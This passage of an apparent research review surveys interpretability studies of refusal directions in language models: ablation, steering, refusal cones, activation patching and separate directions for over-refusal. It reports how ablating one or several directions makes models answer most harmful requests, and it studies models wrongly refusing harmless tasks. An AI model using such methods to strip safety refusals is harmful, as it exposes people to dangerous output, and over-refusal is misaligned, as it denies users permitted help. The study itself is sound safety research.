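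Billa's result also seems to conflict with the 21% compliance that *Refusal Structure Across Models* reports for the same model. The difference in interventions could explain this. Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, while subtraction lowers it by a fixed amount and can take it below zero. If harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-1B have an average coordinate well below zero, ablation would move harmful prompts only part of the way to that average. Different prompts and scoring may also contribute.

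The layer at which an intervention works can also depend on the kind of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components, one tied to harmful requests and another to requests about the model itself. Ablating the component for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layer 20. Ablating the other component had a moderate effect at layer 9, which stayed about the same through layer 31. At layer 31, ablating the component for harmful requests also changed the style of the remaining refusals, from "I cannot provide" to impersonal warnings about danger. In late layers, the direction therefore seems to carry at least some information about how the model phrases a refusal.

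### What a layer writes and what has accumulated

Most studies measure the refusal direction in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also measured it in a layer's output before the model adds it to the stream, a point they call the write site. They studied Mistral-7B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a continually updated internal state instead of attention.

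They tested the directions against a jailbreak that got both models to comply 98% of the time, adding a direction whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. Within each model, they kept the size of the push constant and varied where they measured the direction and where they added it. The last two columns give the share of answers that a judge model still rated unsafe.

| Direction measured in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
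|---|---|---|---|
| New write | New write | 6% | 15% |
| New write | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the direction was measured but not clearly on where it was added, since the confidence intervals for 15% and 23% overlap.

For example, suppose earlier layers have made harmful and harmless prompts differ by 6 units along a topic direction unrelated to refusal, and the current layer adds a difference of 3 units along the direction that causes refusal. In (topic, refusal) coordinates, the difference in the layer's output is (0, 3), which points purely along refusal, but the difference in the residual stream is (6, 3), which points mostly along topic. Raising the refusal coordinate by 5 using the residual-stream direction also moves the activation 10 units along the topic direction, which could easily break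 the output.

Much of the output Bosco and Srinivasan saw was broken. In a related comparison on Falcon-Mamba, steering with a direction from the residual stream left only about a tenth of the answers to harmful prompts coherent, and the judge counted the repetitive text as compliance. The 100% in the table therefore measures how often the model failed to refuse, not how often it gave useful harmful answers. The residual direction did work over a narrow range of smaller pushes. Arditi and colleagues also took their directions from the residual stream and induced refusal with them in 13 models, so measuring at the write site gives a cleaner direction but isn't necessary to get a usable one.

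In the transformers, the write site is the attention output, but the feed-forward output gave an equally usable direction. This weakens the case for attributing refusal to one kind of component.

### Restoring refusal from a single layer

Researchers can try to restore lost refusals by copying in activations from a run that still refuses. Lee and colleagues did this with models that had lost their refusals through further training. They replaced the compromised model's state at one layer, at every token, with the original model's state for the same prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored no refusals at layer 10 and nearly all of them at layer 18. States from a different harmful prompt restored refusal only about half the time at layer 18, so the copied information was partly specific to the request.

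Lee and colleagues tested whether this sharp step marks the location of refusal by protecting all the layers up to about that depth and repeating the training. With enough harmful training data, changes in the later layers still removed refusal, and the step moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. A healthy state at layer 18 can be enough for a model to refuse, but only if the later layers still respond to it.

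Restoring a single direction at layer 22 of OLMo-2-13B, instead of the whole state, brought refusal back on all the test prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring one direction at one layer recovered at most 39% as much refusal as restoring the whole state. Adding the original refusal direction back over a band of layers did no better in Llama, where refusal reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the original model. In Qwen, refusal reached 0.98, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

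In *Question, Then Affirm* (November 2026), Xu, Wang and Zhu attempted a restoration in an undamaged model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They gave it each claim in three forms: as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". The model refused 29.6% of statements, 8.3% of questions and 19.4% of affirmed questions, although an affirmed question endorses the claim just as the statement does. The restoration experiments cover the 13 of 108 sets in which the model refused only the statement.

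The team intervened at layer 52 of 64. They replaced the model's state over the last 21 prompt positions of the affirmed question with its state for the statement, and refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. They then divided the difference between the two states into a part along the shift from statement to question and a remainder. Adding only the part along the shift restored refusal in 11 cases, while adding only the remainder restored it in none. When they removed the first part's component along a separately measured refusal direction, at just the last two positions, adding what was left of that part restored refusal in only one case.

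This is better evidence for mediation than most steering experiments. The change came from the model's own response to a matched prompt, so its size was natural, and most of its effect depended on the component along the refusal direction. The same change had no effect when Xu and colleagues added it to the plain question, where the refusal coordinate started lower. When they added the missing amount along the refusal direction, refusal returned in 11 of 13 cases, compared with one for a random direction of equal size. They still caution that a single direction doesn't fully determine refusal, and they chose the 13 cases because the mismatch was present.

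Those restorations required the matching statement for every prompt. To test whether one correction would work across prompts, the team averaged the difference over the 13 cases and added it to new affirmed questions. This restored refusal in 11 of 15 cases and caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless controls. Adding the average of only the part along the statement-to-question shift restored refusal in 2 of 15, although that part had worked well case by case. Either that part points in different directions for different prompts, or averaging made it too small.

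The team's results give no reason to think that refusal happens at layer 52 in particular. In the experiment used to choose a layer, layers 51 to 55 all gave the same result, and the team picked 52 on a secondary measure. They later ran a sweep over all 64 layers, replacing the last two prompt positions at each layer and measuring how much of the gap in the model's first-token scores this closed. Through layer 24 it closed at most 3% of the gap. The figure rose to 40% at layer 37 and 80% at layer 50, then levelled off at 87% to 89% from layer 51 to layer 60. The gradual rise could mean that many layers each add to the difference. It could also reflect attention gradually moving information into the last two positions, the only ones replaced.

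## Searching for other directions that control refusal

Layer-by-layer experiments vary where researchers intervene, but most still compute each direction as a difference in means. That method gives one vector per layer and token position, no matter how many separate things make a model refuse. Testing whether other directions control refusal requires a method that doesn't rely on averages.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues use gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. They start from a random vector, measure how far it falls short of a set of goals, and repeatedly adjust it in whatever way reduces the shortfall fastest. The model's parameters stay fixed.

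### Turning "controls refusal" into a target

The team requires a refusal direction to have two properties. Monotonic scaling means the model becomes steadily more likely to refuse as researchers add more of the direction. Surgical ablation means erasing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless requests.

Three loss terms combine these properties into a single number to minimise. The ablation loss is high if the model gives a low probability to a compliant answer to a harmful request when the direction is erased. The addition loss is high if the model gives a low probability to a refusal of a harmless request when the direction is added. The retain loss is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on harmless requests with and without the direction.

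Arditi and colleagues used similar criteria to choose among difference-in-means directions. The search here uses the criteria to adjust the vector itself, so a direction can score well without matching any average difference between prompts.

Causing refusal and removing it are partly separate goals. When the team trained a direction for Llama-3-8B with the addition loss but not the ablation loss, ablating it produced harmful answers only 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% when they used both. The model's ordinary refusals therefore may not depend on a direction trained to cause refusals.

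With all three losses, the optimised directions perform about as well under ablation as difference-in-means directions. Ablating either kind led to harmful answers about 80% of the time in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 77% for the optimised direction and 79% for the difference in means. The main advantage of gradient descent is that it isn't limited to a short list of candidates. In Qwen2.5-7B, only one difference-in-means direction from all the combinations of layer and token passed the original study's selection rules.

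### Cones of refusal directions

If gradient descent can find one such direction, it may be able to find a whole region of them. Wollschläger and colleagues look for a cone, which they define as

R = { λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 }, leaving out the zero vector

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length one and N is the cone's dimension. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The weights cannot be negative because subtracting b₂ would push against refusal. The team calls the region a concept cone, since every direction in it should control the same concept.

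They trained each cone by applying the three losses both to the vectors at its edges and to random directions from its interior. They then tested it by drawing 256 directions from the finished cone and ablating each separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

As the number of dimensions grows, more and more of the sampled directions have little effect on refusal. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this happens at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions become much less effective at five dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models support more dimensions because their residual streams are wider, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions that affect refusal. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter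 one.

Adding directions from these cones still works at cone dimensions where ablating them begins to fail. Geometry may partly explain this. Suppose later layers depend on only one direction d, and a cone direction b has cosine similarity c with d. Adding b raises the coordinate along d by a fraction c of the amount added, but ablating b from an activation that lies along d lowers that coordinate by only a fraction c². For five perpendicular directions spread evenly around d, c is about 0.45, so adding one of them has 45% of the effect of adding d itself, while ablating one removes 20% of the signal. A five-dimensional cone could therefore surround a single direction that matters. But losing 20% of the signal would seldom stop refusal, so this can't easily explain why ablation works at all in cones of that size.

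If different directions in a cone act through different mechanisms, removing several at once should reduce refusal more than removing one. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, compared the two on Qwen 2.5 and the Qwen 3 family of reasoning models. He tested the cone method and his own method, which fits a nonlinear predictor of whether a prompt is harmful and finds the directions along which the predictor's output changes fastest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

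| Model | Difference in means | Cone: one → five directions | Winninger's method: one → five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | not tested | 0.06 → 0.19 |

Extra cone dimensions add little in any of these models, which suggests that most directions in a cone produce the same effect in different ways. Winninger's additional directions add much more. In the two largest models, no method could stop most refusals with one direction, and in Qwen3-14B even five directions weren't enough. Ablating up to ten random directions changed nothing in either model, so the gains aren't explained by general disruption.

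Yet Winninger's later directions lack one of the two defining properties of a refusal direction, which is that adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts. When he tested this on Qwen3-8B, the first direction caused refusals, the second did so on some prompts before the output turned to nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. He leaves open whether the model or a mistake in his implementation caused this. He also regards measurement as the study's main problem, because a judge model's score can change with the judge's instructions.

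The number of directions may depend on how developers taught a model to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B using stable rank, which roughly counts how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation in a set of vectors. For the opening tokens of the refusals in a training set, the stable rank is

1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

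The variety of refusal openings can be measured by a number that is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. Labunets found that training on more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank in the resulting activation changes, and with refusals that better survived the ablation of a single direction. This case study covers only one small model, but it suggests that refusal might look one-dimensional in a model because its developers trained it on stock phrases.

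### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The edges of a cone are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves an activation's coordinates along the others unchanged. In symbols, if r · v = 0, then

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

This holds only at the moment of the intervention, because the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation with a coordinate of 4 along both r and v, and the next layer adds half of the v coordinate to the r coordinate. The r coordinate normally rises to 6, but it stays at 4 if a researcher ablates v first. Without ablation, then, a third of the later signal along r comes from v, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

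Wollschläger and colleagues also trained a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B to be perpendicular to the difference in means. They ablated each direction in turn and tracked the other across all layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so two perpendicular directions that both control refusal may be part of the same causal chain.

The team proposes a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l in a chosen set,

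cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l with μ ablated, λ)

and the same equation holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here cos is cosine similarity and x_l is the activation at layer l. In words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other, even after later layers have acted on them. To find such directions, the team adds a fourth loss that penalises any change in these similarities at the final prompt token. They apply it only to the first 90% of the layers, because applying it near the output constrains the model's words too tightly.

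They then searched repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction found before it. Several directions met this requirement and affected refusal much more than random vectors did, but each was fairly weak alone. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first independent direction led to harmful answers around 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the difference in means, and later directions were generally weaker. This decline could mean that the model has only a few such directions, or that each added constraint makes the search harder.

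In Gemma 2 2B, harmful compliance rises with each additional independent direction that the team ablates. With four or more ablated, it exceeds the level reached by ablating the single difference-in-means direction, though each further direction adds less. The team takes this as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. That is reasonable, but a single mechanism could produce the same pattern. If one late step adds up four signals and triggers refusal when the total is high enough, erasing the signals one by one would also raise compliance step by step. The definition of independence wouldn't rule out such a step if it lay in the last tenth of the network or along a direction that nobody tracked.

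In contrast, ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers together did no better than ablating one. A larger effect was possible, since four independent directions did more. The most likely explanation is that the difference-in-means directions at different layers capture the same signal as it passes through the network.

Several layers may contribute to refusal, but their difference-in-means directions are poor evidence that they contribute different things. To show that they do, a researcher must find the additional directions another way or show that particular layers write different information. The result may not hold for every model, and the team gives no figures for it. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, however, reports a modest gain from combining directions from four layers in Llama-3.2-1B.

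### Does the model use the directions that gradient descent finds?

The main objection to counting cones and independent directions as refusal mechanisms is that an optimised direction may work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues raise the same objection about patching.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns its input. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second would only affect it if it weren't 0. For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace their coordinate along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the one from a run with an input of 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, although the third unit,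 which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used gradient descent to find a direction inside a feed-forward block that previous work had judged unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. The reduction was only 14% after they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the entire block slightly increased the preference for the correct name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

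In the residual stream, by contrast, an optimised direction reversed the model's preference on average, and it still did so after Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the relevant attention heads don't read. They attribute the difference to everything earlier components write at a token position having to pass through the stream. They recommend searching for directions there and checking more than their effect on the output. Wollschläger and colleagues do search in the residual stream, but they don't identify which components write to their directions or read from them.

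In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations. For example, the third unit of the small network obviously carries the signal, but when they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output and patch along the rest, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

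That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, but so does rescaling the remainder of the suspect diagonal direction. The network is too small for this test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one, so resolving the dispute depends on evidence from real models. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 Small made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a single one can matter without changing the final choice.

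Ablation can mislead in a related way, even in the residual stream. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers cause refusal when the second exceeds 2.5, whatever the first is. Harmful requests give (8, 5) and harmless ones give (8, 0).

| Intervention with b = (0.8, 0.6) | Result | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate b on a harmful request | (0.48, −0.64) | Complies |
| Add 5b to a harmless request | (12, 3) | Refuses |
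| Ablate b on a harmless request | (2.88, −3.84) | Complies, as before |

The direction b satisfies all three losses, but it lies mostly along a number the model doesn't use. Ablation works so well because the constant 8 gives the activation a large coordinate along b, and removing it also lowers the second number. With more unused numbers, other directions perpendicular to b could pass the same tests, so a model that uses one direction could appear to use several.

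Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all their directions on the same targets, which may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. They generated those targets with the difference-in-means direction, ablating it to produce the compliant answers and adding it to produce the refusals. The search therefore favours any direction that has the same effects as the difference-in-means direction. Perpendicular directions could do this by producing the same activations a few layers later.

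They respond to the worry that the model never uses such a direction by saying that inputs can also move activations along it. This shows that some text can have that effect, but not that ordinary harmful requests do, or that refusal depends on the direction when they do.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, provides indirect evidence. It fits refusal cones to recorded activations instead of to the effects of interventions, then measures the margin between harmful and harmless prompts along directions sampled from each cone. By the third dimension, the smallest margin is close to zero in all three models tested. A direction with no margin can't be what distinguishes the requests a model refuses from those it answers, even if intervening on it changes whether the model refuses. These cones differ from those of Wollschläger and colleagues, but the same measurement would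 be a useful check on theirs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend the objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, arguing that behaviour alone can never single out one direction. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to changes in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then adding v has the same effect as adding v + v₀, so no test of outputs can tell them apart.

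Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after one of its middle layers and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected. The argument could still hold approximately, since many directions may have very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments cover two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to a steering vector barely changed the results. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found little difference in effect, even for a pair with a cosine similarity of −0.54. They read this as proof that very different directions can do the same job. But such vectors would also give similar results if neither steered the model much, so the theoretical argument is stronger than this experiment.

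### The case for nonlinear structure

Cones and independent directions still describe refusal with straight lines through activation space. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal has a nonlinear structure. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts in six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, then compressed them into a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and designed to keep similar points close together.

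The score for each result is the average distance between prompts of the same class minus the average distance between prompts of different classes, after rescaling. A score of 0 means that the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, scored better than PCA in every model. In Qwen2-1.5B, for example, the best scores were −0.44 with PCA, −0.71 with t-SNE and −0.89 with UMAP. Under PCA, the separation was clearest in the early layers of the Qwen models, but it developed gradually toward the later layers in the Llama models.

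These scores don't show that the model represents refusal nonlinearly. t-SNE and UMAP pull neighbouring points into compact groups, which can improve a distance-based score even when a flat boundary already separates the classes perfectly. PCA can hide such a boundary if topic accounts for most of the variation among prompts and harmfulness for only a little, because the leading components will then mainly reflect topic.

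A better test trains a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the full activations and compares their accuracy. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for spatial information and treats much higher accuracy from the nonlinear classifier as the sign of nonlinear encoding. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't make that comparison or intervene on the activations, and they sort prompts by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refuses them. Their results therefore concern how models distinguish two collections of prompts.

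In Qwen3.5-VL-27B, Xu and colleagues could tell statements, questions and affirmed questions apart as early as layer 1, but could predict which prompts the model would refuse only in much later layers. At each layer, they scored held-out prompts by their coordinate along the difference-in-means direction between refused and answered prompts. In layers 50 to 55, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time. A nonlinear method could therefore predict refusal only slightly better than a single direction in those layers, at least for those prompts.

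There is still good reason to doubt that language models encode every feature as a linear direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that they almost certainly don't, but that linear directions approximate some features well, and it lists refusal among the features that researchers have successfully changed using such directions. The sub-clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues found among harmful prompts in the middle layers of Qwen2-1.5B may also be meaningful. They could correspond to different reasons for refusing or just to different topics, and we can't determine which from a plot of harmful against harmless prompts.

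## Comparing refusals given for different reasons or taught in different ways

Most of the directions described so far come from harmful requests. Chat models also decline harmless requests they cannot fulfill, such as transcribing a recording they cannot hear, and requests that are too vague to answer. If every refusal passes through one bottleneck, directions computed from different kinds of refusal should share a large component, and removing that component should stop every kind of refusal.

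### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six involve requests that are harmful or that safety policies restrict: general harm, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and a second collection of safety cases. Four involve requests that a model can't properly fulfil, because they treat it as a person, exceed its abilities, leave out information or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing safe requests). However, the refused prompts used to find its direction are labelled unsafe in XSTest, so the direction doesn't isolate over-refusal.

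For each kind of refusal, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6 and averages 0.55 over all 55 pairs. The directions for hate speech and crime are the most similar, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest are almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind have an average similarity above 0.95. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and policy refusals and one for requests the model can't fulfil.

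Kinds of refusal could also differ because their prompts are about different subjects. To check this, the team sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every kind of refusal covers many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the direction from the rewritten prompts, and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests. Steering with the direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 without steering to 26. Four of the six rewritings shifted the stated reason as intended. The directions therefore partly reflect the reason for refusing, not just the subject.

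### Steering along any of them

If the directions controlled separate mechanisms, steering along each one might affect different requests. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group.

At the strengths used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made Llama refuse 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, and left Qwen's refusal rates about where they started, at 50% and 47%.

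Any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything, so results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of harmless prompts with the four directions for requests it can't fulfil, and 56% to 82% with the other seven. At a strength of 60, three of the first four made it refuse 66% to 71% of harmless prompts and 95% to 100% of harmful ones. The crime direction gave almost the same rates at a strength of 30, with 66% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones refused. So in Gemma, the directions need different strengths but lead to similar trade-offs between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

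The trade-offs vary somewhat more in Llama. At a moderate strength, all 11 directions made the model refuse 30% to 34% of harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it refused ranged from 46% to 60%.

The wording of the refusals depends much more on the direction. The team steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a judge model classify the reason given. In Gemma, the directions for requests that treat the model as a person and for requests beyond its abilities always produced refusals about what an AI can do. The direction for incomplete requests mostly made the model say it didn't understand. The other two models followed this pattern less closely. In Llama, for example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

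### Removing them

Ablation gives a different result. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction in turn on a shared pool of requests from all 11 categories. For some of the directions, the table shows the share of refusals that ablation removed.

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
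| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Equal mix of all categories, average of five | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Most effective general direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The numbers in the Llama column may all be too high, because Llama was tested on prompts that a Qwen model had refused, and it may answer some of them without any intervention.

In their main results, the team describes the bottom row as an equal mix of all 11 categories and concludes that the categories share a common refusal component. But their detailed results show that the row's figures are the best from several ways of choosing prompts. The Llama and Gemma figures come from a filtered selection across the categories, and each is the best of five attempts. The Qwen figure comes from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, which is also the source of the general-harm direction.

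Two directions from the same dataset removed 87.1% and 12.5% of refusals in the same model, so variety among categories can't fully explain the stronger effect. The choice of individual prompts must matter a great deal, perhaps including the harmless ones. All the mixed directions use the same 32 harmless prompts, which the team selected separately from those used for the single-category directions.

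The low figures also don't show that each category has its own mechanism. In Gemma, ablating the direction for professional advice removed none of the 227 refusals, even though the pool includes requests for professional advice. If advice refusals depended mainly on that direction, the ablation should have removed at least those refusals.

The geometry that makes adding cone directions more effective than ablating them also explains part of the contrast here. At the average similarity of 0.55, adding a direction has 55% of the effect of adding the one that matters, but ablating it removes 30% of the signal. If 11 directions all had pairwise similarities of 0.55, their average direction would have a similarity of 0.77 with each, and ablating it would remove 59%. Ablating a mixed direction could therefore stop many refusals that remain after ablating any single category's direction.

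The team also tested which kinds of refusal depend on one safety direction by ablating it in all three models, using 47 prompts per category that Gemma had refused. In Gemma, refusal fell from 100% to between 0% and 15% for the safety and policy categories and XSTest, and to between 34% and 45% for the four kinds of request the model can't fulfil. More than half of the refusals unrelated to safety therefore depended on a safety direction, but many remained without it.

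### A shared core and a tail

Joad and colleagues explain these results with sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Some features, which they call the core, rank highly for every kind of refusal. Others, such as those linked to unsupported media or harassment, rank highly for only one or a few kinds and form a tail. On this account, each of the 11 directions is a different mix of core and tail features. Steering along any direction activates the core, so the model refuses, while the tail affects how it words the refusal.

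Steering with features supports this account. Adding the average direction of a category's top 10 features generally made Gemma and Llama refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while random features had a much weaker effect. The results varied, though, and with the crime features Llama refused 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones.

The evidence for the size of the core is less convincing. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the 16,384 features appear among the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. But few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused from answered prompts. Such features could appear in all 11 lists even if they have nothing to do with refusal. The feature labels are also uncertain. The team gave the same feature a label about malware requests when they examined crime prompts, and one about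 transcribing attached media when they examined requests beyond the model's abilities.

Under the core-and-tail account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. On this account, refusals for quite different reasons share a common part, and strengthening that part is enough to cause refusal. But a direction averaged from harmful prompts leaves out much of what distinguishes one refusal from another, and some refusals persist when that direction is removed.

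### Refusing harmless requests

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that a model uses a different mechanism when it wrongly refuses a harmless request than when it refuses a harmful one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that was sometimes alarming. They count any refusal of these tasks as over-refusal, whatever the text contains. That definition is debatable, since some developers may want a model to refuse to translate instructions for making a toxic gas.

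The main analysis covers 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. The team counted the principal components needed to account for 80% of the variation among the activations. Over-refusals needed more components than refusals of harmful requests, and the gap lasted through the middle layers. The count reflects every difference between the prompts, such as task and subject, so a higher count doesn't by itself mean more directions control over-refusal.

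The team extended the study to 12 tasks and two more models. They computed directions separately for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single best direction could capture, which addresses the question more directly than the first measure.

| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

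The order is the same in all three models, but the gap is large only in Llama, so Maskey and colleagues treat the result for over-refusal as established in Llama and weaker elsewhere. Noise may add to the gap, because directions computed from few examples can differ by chance. Of the 233 over-refusals in the extended Llama dataset, 155 come from one task, keyword identification, while several tasks contribute fewer than 20 each.

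In Llama, activations for over-refused prompts stay close to those for answered prompts from the same task. At layer 12, the distance between the two groups is about half the average distance between tasks. Over-refusal therefore looks like a small shift within a task's region rather than a move into one region shared by all refusals.

Ablation also partly separated the two kinds of refusal. Removing the direction for harmful requests lowered refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusal from 55% to 25%. An intervention tailored to each task eliminated over-refusal but also lowered refusal of harmful requests to 30%. Both interventions reduced both kinds of refusal, but by different amounts.

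Joad and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-9B. They computed one direction from harmless prompts that the model had refused (over-refusals) and another from harmful prompts that it had refused. The average similarity between the two was only about 0.10. The over-refusal direction also varied across datasets. The direction computed from over-refusals in XSTest had a similarity of just 0.15 with directions computed from a large pool of over-refusals, but 0.53 with the direction for harmful requests. This fits the idea that over-refusals have no single direction of their own, although the XSTest direction is based on only 23 refused prompts.

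### Not knowing and not being allowed

Models also decline when they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. To keep the prompts as similar as possible, they wrote 213 sets of four on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, another asks for something sensitive, and each of these two has a matching version that the model should answer. For example, the first might ask for an invented person's phone number and the second for a real private individual's.

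The team tested three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets for which all six models refused the two intended prompts and answered the two controls. They then subtracted the controls from the refused prompts to get one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for safety refusals.

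The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models at the layer where they were most alike. The similarity is somewhat lower at a typical layer, but it stayed high in later layers. These values are well above many of the similarities Joad and colleagues found between safety refusals and refusals of requests the model can't fulfil. One likely reason is that matched prompts remove differences in topic and format that would otherwise lower the similarity.

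Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the direction midway between the two. This isn't additional evidence, because it follows from the similarity. For two directions with cosine similarity c, the projection onto the midpoint is

√((1 + c) / 2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

The overlap was more lopsided when the team trained classifiers to tell refused prompts from their controls. A classifier trained on safety prompts was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, about the same as on safety prompts. One trained on knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. A simpler explanation is that invented names and facts are easy to detect. A classifier trained on knowledge prompts can rely on them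 and then fail on safety prompts, which don't contain any.

The team describes refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why in later layers. They projected both differences onto the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that isn't shared with safety. The projections stayed near zero through most of the network and separated only in the last layers. At the final layer, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words about law and privacy.

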